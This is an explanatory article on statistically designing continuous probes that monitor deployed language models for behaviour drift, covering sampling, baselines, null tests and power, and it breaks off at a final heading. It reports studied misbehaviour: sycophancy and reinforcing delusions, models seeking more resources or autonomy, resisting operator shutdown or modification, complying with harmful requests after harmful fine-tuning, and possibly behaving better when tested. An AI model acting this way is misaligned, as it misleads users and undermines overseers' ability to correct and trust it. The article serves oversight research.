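# Continuous behaviour probing of deployed AI models: design, statistical power and sparse detection

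## What a continuous behaviour probe measures

A continuous behaviour probe measures how an AI model's behaviour changes after release. It repeatedly sends a set of test questions to the live model, scores the replies for a behaviour such as flattery or the refusal of dangerous requests, and compares the scores over time. Most of the models tested are large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

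Safety testing before release covers only the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the results stay valid only until the next update, and that there is little transparency about how often updates happen. Users interact with a deployed system, which consists of the model, its settings, its tools and filters, the servers that run it, and a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation). Any of these parts can change. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on the platform X in three separate incidents in 2025. In the same year, Anthropic traced a spell of poor replies to faults in its serving software.

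### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) brought the problem to wide attention. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions of each model through its API, the interface that lets software send text to a model. The researchers put the same questions to both versions and scored the answers on four tasks.

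| Task and number of questions | What counts | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers (500) | correct answers | 97.6% to 2.4% | 7.4% to 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | direct answers | 21% to 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Programming exercises (50) | programs accepted | 52% to 10% | 22% to 2% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | exact solutions | up about 2 points | up about 2 points |

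The prime-number figures appear to show a sharp fall in GPT-4's accuracy. When asked whether 17077 is prime, the March version gave four steps of working and the right answer, while the June version gave only "No".

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, disputed the idea that GPT-4 had lost ability. They distinguish capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a given prompt. Capabilities come from pre-training, a long first stage so expensive that developers never repeat it for the largest models. Behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that developers run regularly, so behaviour should change while capability stays mostly the same. They also checked the 500 numbers and found that all were prime.

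The origin of the questions supports them. Chen and colleagues took the numbers from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which used 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 so that the correct answer would always be "Yes". Zhang and colleagues wanted to see how a model defends a wrong answer, and a model that denies that a prime is prime will usually offer a false factorisation, which is easy to check. As a test of arithmetic, though, the set is seriously flawed, because accuracy is just the rate at which a model answers "Yes", and a model that gives that answer every time scores 100%.

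Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tried 500 composite numbers from the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called a number prime and the June version almost always called it composite, while GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were about equally bad at the task and that each tended to give the same answer whatever the number. Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers to a revised version of their paper that August.

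The programming result has a similar flaw, though the critique overstates it. The June versions put triple quotation marks around their programs, markup that makes code display neatly on a web page. LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, tests submissions with an automatic checker, which rejected the extra marks, so programs lost credit for their formatting. The checker accepted a program only if it passed LeetCode's tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor were not quite right when they also wrote that nobody had checked whether the code was correct. When Chen and colleagues later stripped out the extra text, GPT-4's score no longer fell between March and June but rose from 52% to 70%.

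Neither correction makes the drift disappear. GPT-4 switched from "Yes" to "No" on hundreds of identical questions. The programming prompt had asked for "the code only", and software that used the replies directly would have broken in June. But these changes do not by themselves establish a loss of mathematical or programming skill. Likewise, a probe measures only replies to its own questions under its own scoring rule, and any broader claim needs a separate argument.

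### The five parts

Comparing two dates also misses what happens between them. *ChatLog* (2023) tracks ChatGPT's scores month by month. On a test of recognising emotions in text, it scored 24.90% in June, 28.88% in July and 25.10% in September, so testing only in June and September would have shown almost no change. Other scores jumped between March and April and again between June and July, which fits the release of new versions better than gradual decay.

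A continuous probe narrows these gaps. It consists of questions, a sampling schedule, an evaluator, a baseline and an alarm rule. For example, a small probe might collect 100 replies a day, two to each of 50 questions, to detect one unwanted behaviour, agreeing with a user's false claim.

The questions are then 50 messages in which a user asserts something false. A reworded message does not count statistically as a new question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, writes six paraphrases of most questions but treats the six as one unit, because their answers tend to be correlated.

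The sampling schedule sets how many replies the probe collects and when. A probe that collects two replies to each of 50 questions every day gathers 700 a week. Collecting all 700 on Sundays would leave the other six days unmonitored.

An evaluator scores each reply. It can be a fixed rule, like LeetCode's checker, or a human rater. Chen and colleagues, for example, labelled the replies to their 100 sensitive questions by hand. At 100 replies a day, most people will prefer a judge, which is another AI model that reads and scores each reply. If the judge finds that the deployed system went along with the false claim in 10 of the day's 100 replies, that day's failure rate is 10%.

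That rate means little without a baseline, which usually consists of replies to the same questions from an earlier period. Drift is a change in the rate relative to that baseline. Kaplan points out that a judge with consistent blind spots makes the same errors before and after, so they cancel in the comparison unless the change in behaviour falls entirely inside a blind spot.

The last component is the alarm rule, which sets in advance how large a departure from the baseline, over how many days, triggers an investigation. Without one, someone watching a daily chart fluctuate will eventually mistake noise for a trend.

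### What a probe may be asked

People use the same stream of replies to answer at least three different questions, and evidence that settles one can be nearly useless for another.

A continuous behaviour probe can test whether anything in the deployed system has changed. Chauvin and colleagues count two services as the same only if they produce the same distribution of replies to every prompt. To detect a change, an investigator collects repeated outputs from before and after and compares the two sets statistically. This requires no evaluator, and cheap detectors can work from a single word or fragment of output. But a positive result can come from a harmless change, such as a move to different graphics processors, and does not show whether behaviour got better or worse.

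A probe can also measure whether the rate of a named behaviour has changed. Many individual answers can change while the rate barely moves. When Chen and colleagues gave the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 questions from the US medical licensing exam, 27.9% of the answers differed between versions, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points. To show drift in a rate, a probe needs a definition of the behaviour, an evaluator that recognises it reliably, the same questions on both occasions, and a way to account for chance variation. Defining the behaviour narrowly also helps. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful advice and found a clear shift towards self-interested answers and compliance with harmful requests. A single score averaged over all his questions would have missed this shift.

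Repeating the questions cannot show how common the behaviour is in real use, because designers choose questions that tend to provoke it. A 10% failure rate on those questions is therefore not a 10% failure rate among users. If one real conversation in 1,000 resembles the 50 questions, such conversations would account for failures in about one conversation in 10,000, and everyday messages that nobody thought to test might add many more. Estimating the rate in real use requires a sample of actual conversations, or at least good knowledge of what users ask and how often, which providers have and outsiders mostly lack. In a report on monitoring deployed AI systems, the US standards agency NIST (2026) notes repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring, which start from real use rather than a list of test questions.

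### Chance and the terms for dealing with it

A language model can give different replies to the same question. It builds a reply from tokens (words or pieces of words), and providers deliberately have it pick each token at random in normal use, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. The probabilities themselves can also fluctuate unintentionally, because requests from other users and differences between machines affect the calculation. Chauvin and colleagues found such fluctuations when they repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks.

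Some disagreement between two runs is therefore normal. Chen and colleagues ran a survey of 1,506 opinion questions twice on each of two versions of GPT-3.5. The two runs differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% of the opinions changed between March and June. Kaplan calls this kind of check a null test. It compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where the true difference is zero, to measure how much difference appears anyway.

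Suppose the deployed system in the running example has a long-run failure rate of exactly 10%. A single day's 100 replies may still contain 7 failures or 13. The standard error gives a first estimate of the typical difference between the measured rate and the long-run rate. For a rate *p* from *n* independent replies, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.10 and *n* = 100, it is 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

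A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the observed rate. For a day with 10 failures in 100 replies, the interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The formula assumes that replies are independent, but two replies to the same question are usually similar. If the 50 questions are meant to represent a wider class of questions, the interval should therefore be wider.

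To decide whether the rate has changed, a tester starts from the null hypothesis that it has not. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value is below a threshold fixed beforehand, commonly 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. With a true rate of 10% on both days, the standard error of the difference between two daily rates is about 4.2 percentage points, so the rates must differ by more than about 8 points to be significant at the 5% level.

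A test can raise a false alarm, which is a rejection when nothing has changed, or it can miss a real change. With a 5% threshold and no change, about one test in 20 raises a false alarm, or roughly one every three weeks if the test runs daily. Power is the probability of detecting a real change of a stated size. If the failure rate in the running example doubles from 10% to 20%, a comparison of one day with one earlier day has a power of about one half.

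In the 2023 figures for sensitive questions, GPT-4's rate of direct answers fell by 16 points on 100 questions. If the two sets of replies are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 7 to 25 points. GPT-3.5's rate rose by 6 points, with an interval from roughly 0 to 12. GPT-4's fall is plainly drift, but GPT-3.5's rise might be chance variation in six replies. Kaplan complains that none of the published work on deployed models, including Chen and colleagues and *ChatLog*, states how small a change it could have detected, which makes a report of "no change" hard to use.

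### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

Kaplan makes the same complaint about a more recent study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), although the change there was very large. The study examined how chatbots respond to users who show signs of mania or drift into conspiracy theories. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user in 20-turn conversations that started from 14 opening messages. Graders marked each reply for negative behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and for positive ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and rated each instance from 1 to 3 for strength. The resulting measure is average intensity per turn rather than a failure rate.

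Kirgis and colleagues ran their test in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an existing benchmark whose makers had tested the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest, in mid-August. They used only the 14 opening messages that both runs shared, and GPT-5 judged both. Negative behaviour outweighed positive behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October positive behaviour outweighed negative by a margin of the same order. OpenAI's documentation describes that API name as a pointer to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI could put a new model behind it without breaking any promise.

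ChatGPT-4o went through the same procedure on both occasions and scored roughly the same each time, which makes it less likely that the simulated user or the judge caused the reversal. This is a partial control rather than a null test, because nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT-4o stayed fixed.

The size of the October margin depends on who graded the conversations. Human graders put positive behaviour at 5.05 per turn and negative behaviour at 1.95, a ratio below three to one. Kirgis and colleagues rightly compute their standard errors from the spread between the 14 conversations instead of treating the 280 turns as independent, because each turn affects the next. The 95% intervals are about 3.5 to 6.6 for positive behaviour and 0.7 to 3.2 for negative, so the direction of the October margin is reasonably secure even with only 14 conversations.

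So something behind the model's name changed, and specific behaviours changed with it. Two test dates are not enough to determine which day this happened, or whether it happened in one step or several. A daily probe with even a modest number of replies would have had a good chance of narrowing this down, because a reversal this large far exceeds the day-to-day noise in the running example.

The evidence about real use is much thinner. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate their simulated user against real conversations and that their opening messages may not represent what people write. They also repeated the test by hand on the ChatGPT website, where most people use the model. ChatGPT-4o's negative behaviour averaged 12.70 per turn through the API and 7.40 on the website. ChatGPT-5's was slightly higher on the website, at 2.26 compared with 1.95 through the API, so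 no fixed correction would turn an API measurement into an estimate for users.

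## Choosing the questions, settings and baseline

Most of what a probe can detect depends on decisions its designer makes before collecting any replies: what counts as the behaviour, which questions to ask, how to run the model and what to compare the results with. These decisions are hard to revise later, because changing any of them means new replies are no longer comparable with those already collected.

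### The behaviour and its answer categories

In the running example, the probe looks for agreement with a user's false claim. Some replies will clearly correct or accept the claim, but others will call it an interesting thought and move on. The designer has to decide in advance how to count those.

Kaplan's study of drift defines a few answer categories for each behaviour and specifies which one is acceptable. One set of questions offers the model more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. The model can seek the extra, decline it or hedge, and only declining is acceptable. Another set asks whether the model would let its operator stop or modify it, and only unconditional agreement is acceptable. The remaining questions are harmful requests, which the model either refuses or carries out.

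Counting hedges as failures is a judgement call, as Kaplan acknowledges, and a more lenient rule would be defensible. For measuring drift, keeping the same rule matters more than which rule is chosen. If a model stops hedging and starts declining outright, the failure rate falls under Kaplan's rule but doesn't change under a lenient one. Storing the category of every reply, instead of just pass or fail, lets the tester recompute the rate under either rule.

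The format of the reply determines how much interpretation the scoring needs. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) uses exact matching when the prompt restricts the model to a fixed choice such as yes or no. For open replies, a person reads a sample and writes a codebook, which AI models then apply to the rest. For agents, which act on a computer, Parikh compares a record of the agent's actions with its own account of them. Restricting replies to yes or no would make the running example easier to score, but users seldom ask for one-word answers, and a model that can't explain its answer may behave differently.

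A small probe should also concentrate on one or two behaviours. In a preliminary run, Kaplan spread 47 questions over seven behaviours and compared a model before and after harmful training. The overall rate of acceptable answers fell by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval for the change −8.2 to +2.4), while the rate on self-interest fell by about 18 points. The largest of seven measured changes tends to be an overestimate, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, in which the rate fell by 12 points.

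### Writing the questions

Kaplan checked every question against four criteria. First, no reasonable reviewer should dispute which answer is right. Second, if the right answer depends on who is in charge, the setting must establish this, for instance through the operator's system prompt, because anyone can claim authority in a chat message. Third, a question about self-interest must test whether the model seeks or accepts more than its task needs. Fourth, if a chat question involves something the model cannot do in a chat, such as sending an email, it should ask what the model would do instead of asking the model to do it.

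The running example needs claims with an undisputed answer, which rules out many tempting ones. One of Parikh's test conversations uses a safe claim, with the user insisting that "5 × 9 = 54". Claims about which economic policy works better are unsuitable because a model that agrees may simply hold a reasonable view. Claims about current events are risky because a false statement about who holds an office can become true while the probe is running.

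The 50 claims should also cover a range of subjects, because a change in the model can affect some far more than others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) measured the damage from techniques that make models cheaper to run. One of them stores each of the model's internal numbers in only 3 bits. On a seven-point scale, this lowered quality by 0.1 points on arithmetic word problems but by 1.1 points on multi-step mathematics. A probe that used only simple arithmetic could easily miss such a change.

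The wording of a question also affects the answers. Parikh gave 45 models 20 choices between two defensible options, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and compared a neutral question with a version that ended in "right?". Replacing "right?" with "maybe?" raised agreement by about 25 percentage points on average. Part of this increase may come from the change in meaning, since "maybe?" also softens the claim the model is agreeing with, but changing one word still had a larger effect than many real updates would.

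The effect of a wording can change between model versions. When the user added "right?", older GPT models agreed slightly more often (by 4 points), while the newest agreed less often (by 28 points). If all 50 messages in the running example ended in "right?", the probe might record a large fall in sycophancy that would not hold for users who sound less sure.

Paraphrases reduce this dependence on one wording. In Kaplan's drift study, a separate model wrote the six paraphrases from a checklist, and Kaplan reviewed each one before use. Answers to the paraphrases were correlated, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, so six paraphrases give much less information than six new questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one,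 equivalent to nine times the variance.

The running example could use two wordings of each question every day, with one reply to each. This would require no more replies than asking one wording twice, but it would give up a useful check described below in the section on the null test.

### Fixed and rotating questions

Asking the same questions every day makes the results comparable across days. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares asking different questions to giving two students exams from different years. If one scores 50% and the other 60%, the second may just have had an easier exam.

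*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests leading models once a day on a fixed set of about 100 everyday tasks with exact answers. A complete run costs less than $50. In a trial in July 2026, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to worsen within days, which a one-off test at launch could not have detected. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release.

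The main run, from 17 to 31 August, is harder to interpret. The three best models kept changing places, which Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take as evidence that performance varies meaningfully from day to day. Chance may explain much of this movement. If a model gets about 80% of 100 questions right, random variation in its answers can give its daily score a standard error of up to 4 points. That is enough to reorder three models with similar scores, so the changes in rank do not show that any of the models changed. Running the whole set twice on the same day would help to separate chance from real daily changes.

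Fixed questions also become less useful over time. The provider receives every question the probe sends, and questions on a public website can enter the training data of later models. According to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), this can happen even when developers act in good faith. Heavy use of a test also encourages developers to adopt methods that happen to suit it. In a behaviour probe, leakage would look like improvement, because the model would learn to correct the 50 familiar claims while still agreeing with unfamiliar ones.

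*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tests for memorisation by comparing a model's performance on a published question and on a paraphrase of it. A model that has memorised the question will do better on the original wording, whereas a model with the underlying skill should do equally well on both. This is more reliable than comparing newer models with older ones, since newer models are more likely to have been trained on the question but are also more capable.

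The designer of the running example could therefore keep one paraphrase of each claim in reserve and measure it at the start and again every few months. If the failure rate falls on the daily wording but not on the reserve wording, leakage is a likely cause. The initial measurement is necessary because Parikh's results show that two wordings may have different failure rates even in a model that has seen neither.

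Replacing all the questions every day would avoid memorisation but bring back the exam problem. A practical compromise is to replace a few at a time. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) uses a shared set of "anchor" questions to put successive periods of a changing question bank on one scale. Anchors with more responses get more weight, and individual anchors can change in difficulty as long as the set as a whole does not. A leaked anchor makes comparisons between periods less reliable, though, because it becomes easier only for the models that have seen it.

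In the running example, the tester might keep 40 claims and replace ten every month, asking the old and new ones side by side for two weeks before the switch. To decide which to replace first, the tester can draw on human testing, where *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)* (2026) recommends tracking each question's age and any trend in its difficulty, since a question that steadily becomes easier may have leaked. In a probe, a real improvement in the model would produce the same trend, so before retiring a question that seems to have become easier, the tester should check whether its reserve paraphrase has become easier too.

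### Sampling settings

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable one. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a smoother chart, unless the low temperature is itself the subject of study.

His argument uses yes-or-no questions on which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the randomness within each question but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. It can also change the average score. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score rises from 2/3 to 3/4, although the model has not changed. Wang observed a similar trade-off in a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the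 noise came from the choice of questions, and at 0.8 most came from randomness in the answers, but the total was about the same.

If a probe repeats the same questions, its results would still fluctuate less at temperature zero, because variation between questions largely drops out of the comparison. The more serious problem is that the probe becomes less sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose a model can answer "yes" or "no" to a false claim, and the probability of the wrong answer rises from 10% to 40%. At temperature zero, the model gives the right answer both times because that answer is still more likely. The probe therefore records no change, while users at the model's normal temperature see four times as many failures.

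Temperature zero does not remove the differences between machines either. In his study of methods for running models more efficiently, Kaplan ran one unmodified model at temperature zero on two machines, and rounding differences made the outputs diverge after a few hundred tokens.

It is safer to use the settings that users get, including the system prompt, tools and amount of reasoning, and to store them with every reply. For agents, these settings include the software that connects the model to a computer. Parikh gave coding agents an instruction based on a false claim that the project's own documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instruction without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's own program and in all six in another program, OpenCode. Six replies per program are too few to establish a difference, but these results are reason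 enough not to switch programs partway through a series.

Time of day is also a setting. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked a dated snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.63 with no long-term trend. But daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages, with a total swing of about 0.14. They suggest that providers may use processing that takes less compute when their servers are busy, although they cannot confirm this from their data. They tested only one problem and one model.

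Even so, a daily or weekly cycle could be mistaken for drift if the baseline replies came from weekday mornings and the new ones from a weekend. The running example can avoid this at no extra cost by spreading its 100 requests across the day and making important comparisons between whole weeks.

### A stored baseline or a reference model

The simplest baseline is a stored set of earlier replies. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that uses one and repeats its measurement every few hours.

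A stored baseline should be much larger than a day's sample, because chance error in the baseline shifts every later comparison in the same direction. When Kaplan used a single reference reply per question in a pilot, about half the variance in his comparisons was common to all the versions he tested. With two reference replies, this shared part fell to 12%. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses 50 reference samples per prompt and only three for each daily check. In the running example, two weeks of baseline sampling would supply 28 replies per question and cover every day of the week twice.

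A stored baseline can mislead because the scoring can change as well as the model. If the provider updates the judge in March, April's replies may score differently from January's even though the deployed system is the same. A tester who keeps the text of every reply can rescore old and new replies with the same judge.

The tester can also run a reference model alongside the deployed system, with the same questions, schedule and judge. An open-weight model is a good choice because the tester can download its weights and keep them fixed. If both models appear to change on the same day, the likely cause is the judge or the probe's own software. A dated model version from the deployed system's provider would also reveal some faults in shared servers, but outsiders cannot verify that it stays the same.

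When several companies serve the same open-weight model, their versions can be used as references for one another. The public site that accompanies *Behavioral Fingerprints* compares each company's version with the pooled behaviour of all of them. This can identify one company that has changed something, but it would miss a change that they all made together.

A reference model uses part of the budget, and subtracting its change from the deployed system's change adds noise to the result. If both measurements are equally noisy, subtraction increases the standard error by about 40%. With 100 replies a day, it makes more sense to give the reference a few dozen replies a week and use them to check the test setup than to subtract its score every day.

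### Pairing the same question before and after

Once the questions are fixed, the tester should compare each question's failure rate with its own earlier rate. The tester subtracts the earlier rate from the later one for each of the 50 questions, averages the differences, and calculates the standard error from their spread.

This helps because questions vary in how often they provoke failure. If *A* is a question's score before and *B* its score after, the variance of the difference is

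Var(*B* − *A*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is large when the questions that provoked failures before still do so afterwards. An unpaired analysis leaves this term out and so overstates the noise. Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, to show how much pairing helps. If two models each solve about half of the exercises, their scores must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

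In the running example, the gain from pairing depends on how the failures are distributed across questions. Suppose 40 of the 50 claims never fool the model and the other ten fool it half the time, which gives an overall failure rate of 10%. With two replies per question each day, the difference between two days has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the questions stay the same, and about 5.1 points if the tester draws 50 new claims of the same kind every day. Keeping the same questions and using a two-week baseline instead of a single earlier day lowers the standard error to 2.3 points. If each of the 50 claims fooled the model 10% of the time, pairing would gain nothing because the questions would all have the same failure rate.

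Wang's measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers, so how much pairing helps for behaviours such as flattery is less certain. Still, pairing requires no extra replies, only a record of which question each reply answers.

### The null test

In his drift study, Kaplan combined these choices and checked whether the result worked. He used 30 questions on self-interest and 30 on accepting oversight, each in six paraphrases, plus 35 harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. He tested two small open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no reasoning phase.

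Each configuration (one version of a model with one group of settings) answered every question twice, giving 790 replies, or about eight days of the running example's budget. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, judged the replies, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons on self-interest.

The null test compares these two sets of answers, whose true difference is zero. Across 40 configurations, the two measurements of self-interest typically differed by about 3 points, but in both directions, so the average difference was 0.6 points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero in two of the 40 configurations for self-interest, one for oversight and none for harmful requests. Chance alone should produce about two in 40, so the intervals were about as wide as they should be.

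A null test can also reveal software errors. Kaplan's earlier study included a method for speeding up a model that provably leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from tiny rounding effects. When the judge found a difference in quality, the fault had to lie in the experiment, and Kaplan traced two programming errors this way.

The running example includes a null test if each question is worded the same way for both daily replies. The tester can compare all the first replies with all the second ones to see how much of the variation comes from random sampling. Ideally, each day's two replies are collected minutes apart, so that the system has little time to change between them. If the rate varies from day to day by much more than random sampling would explain, there is another cause, such as a daily cycle, a change of server or real drift.

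### Known doses and the smallest detectable change

An instrument that always reads zero would pass a null test, so Kaplan deliberately produced drift. He fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share that had subtly harmful answers, which he calls the dose. He kept the questions and the amount of training the same at every dose, so only the harmful content differed.

He used a model fine-tuned entirely on correct advice as the baseline for these comparisons, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone lowered the share of harmful requests refused by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 points for Qwen without reasoning, compared with the original models. If he had used the original models as the baseline, he would have attributed these changes to the harmful answers.

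Kaplan reports the precision of each comparison as a minimum detectable change, the smallest drift that the design would detect 80% of the time. With reasoning, Qwen gave the acceptable answer on self-interest about 95% of the time, and the minimum detectable change was about 3 points. Without reasoning, Qwen gave the acceptable answer about 85% of the time and Llama about 63%. Their answers varied more, so the minimum detectable change was between 6.5 and 11 points. For the 35 harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, it was 11 to 23 points.

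Kaplan recommends against questions with very high baselines, and his results support this. The noise is smaller near the top of the scale, but the same change in a model may also move the score much less, and the score has almost no room to rise if the model improves. Choosing a baseline therefore requires comparing the size of the movement with the noise, and only a test with known drift can provide that comparison.

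### Reasoning on and off

The main experiment measured self-interest at each dose. The table gives the change in the rate of acceptable answers, in percentage points, relative to the model trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
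| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

At the 75% dose, Qwen drifted by about 1 point with reasoning on (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4) and about 30 points with it off (−39.7 to −21.2). Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap. The trained model was the same in both cases, and only the reasoning setting differed. On new medical questions, this model gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning and 42% without it.

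Measurements inside the model support the larger figure. Kaplan used another team's method to track a pattern in Qwen's internal activity associated with seeking power. At the 75% dose, this pattern had shifted 71% as far as it did at the full dose, and the drift without reasoning had also reached 71% of its full-dose value. However, the internal measure is not specific to harm, since training on correct advice shifted the pattern about twice as far as the harmful answers then shifted it further.

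A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when Qwen could reason for up to 256 tokens, a few sentences that were often cut off. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, although this result is less certain.

Kaplan considers three explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how Qwen answers directly. Reasoning may restore the effect of the model's original safety training. Or the scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show a difference, although that could not hide a drift of 30 points. He found little sign that Qwen was planning to misbehave and then covering it up. Fewer than 2% of replies had unacceptable reasoning followed by an acceptable answer.

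A probe's results therefore apply only to the settings that produced them. If some users use the deployed system with reasoning and others without, the probe has to test both. The running example could use one of its two daily replies per question for each mode and track the two rates separately, but each rate would be noisier and the same-day null test would be lost. A provider that shortens reasoning to save money could sharply increase failures without retraining the model, and the probe should report this as drift.

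A probe also needs a rule for replies cut off by the token limit. Qwen could write up to 8,000 tokens per reply, and after fine-tuning on correct advice it hit that limit at least once on 30% of the test messages. Kaplan discarded the unfinished replies and asked again, but his later tests suggest that the longest reasoning showed more of the drift, so discarding it probably hid some. A probe should count unfinished replies separately, especially since a sudden rise in them is a sign that something has changed.

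The study is a preprint by a single author, who also wrote the questions. It covers two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and most doses were tested with only one training run each. The comparisons made with reasoning turned on used different server sessions, and measurements of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between sessions. The 1-point result therefore means that any drift was too small to distinguish from this variation. The 30-point result comes from a single session, so this variation does not affect it.

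Kaplan also caused the drift himself, by training on thousands of harmful answers. He did not test any provider's real updates, which may change behaviour in subtler or more scattered ways. His questions were easy to recognise as tests, which could matter for a model that behaves better when tested. It is unknown whether reasoning hides drift in larger models. Kaplan cites an earlier experiment in which a model with 32 billion parameters still gave harmful answers with reasoning on, but its training data were either entirely correct or entirely harmful, so it did not cover the intermediate doses of harmful data at which Qwen's reasoning hid the most drift.

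## How many replies it takes to detect a change

A probe's designer first works out how much two samples from an unchanged model usually differ by chance, then how many replies are needed to distinguish a real change from that difference.

### The standard error of a difference

Each reply scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. If the long-run failure rate is *p*, the average score is *p*. The average squared score is also *p*, because squaring changes neither 1 nor 0. The variance of one score is the average squared score minus the square of the average score, which is *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*).

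When replies are independent, their variances add, so the number of failures in *n* replies has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Its square root is the standard error used in the first section.

A comparison involves two rates, each with its own chance error. Their variances add again, because an error in either rate moves the difference. The standard error of the difference is

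SE = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂],

where 1 marks the earlier period and 2 the later one.

### The minimum detectable change

At the 5% significance level, a measured difference counts as a change when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A real change of exactly that size would be detected only about half the time, since chance pushes the measurement down as often as up. To be detected 80% of the time, a real change must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors, because 80% of measurements in a normal distribution lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. The minimum detectable change is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors.

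A tester who worries more about missed changes than about extra work can choose a higher power. With the same number of replies, the minimum detectable change is then 1.16 times as large for 90% power and 1.29 times as large for 95%, according to Kaplan. Keeping the minimum detectable change the same takes about a third more replies for 90% power and two-thirds more for 95%.

For two periods with *n* replies each, rearranging the formula gives

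*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many replies, because the change is squared in the denominator. In the running example, with a baseline failure rate of 10%, comparing one week with another can detect a rise of 4.9 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 2.4 points requires comparing four weeks with another four.

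Here *n* is the number of replies in each period, which is easily confused with the total. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether emotional stories sway AI models' approval decisions. With 20 replies per condition, it could detect only shifts of about 44 points or more. For its pooled data, with *n* = 14,618, the paper gives the smallest detectable shift as 2.2 points in the text and 1.6 in a figure caption. The formula gives 1.6 if each of two groups has 14,618 replies, and 2.2 if the 14,618 replies are split between the two groups.

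### Waiting times for the running example

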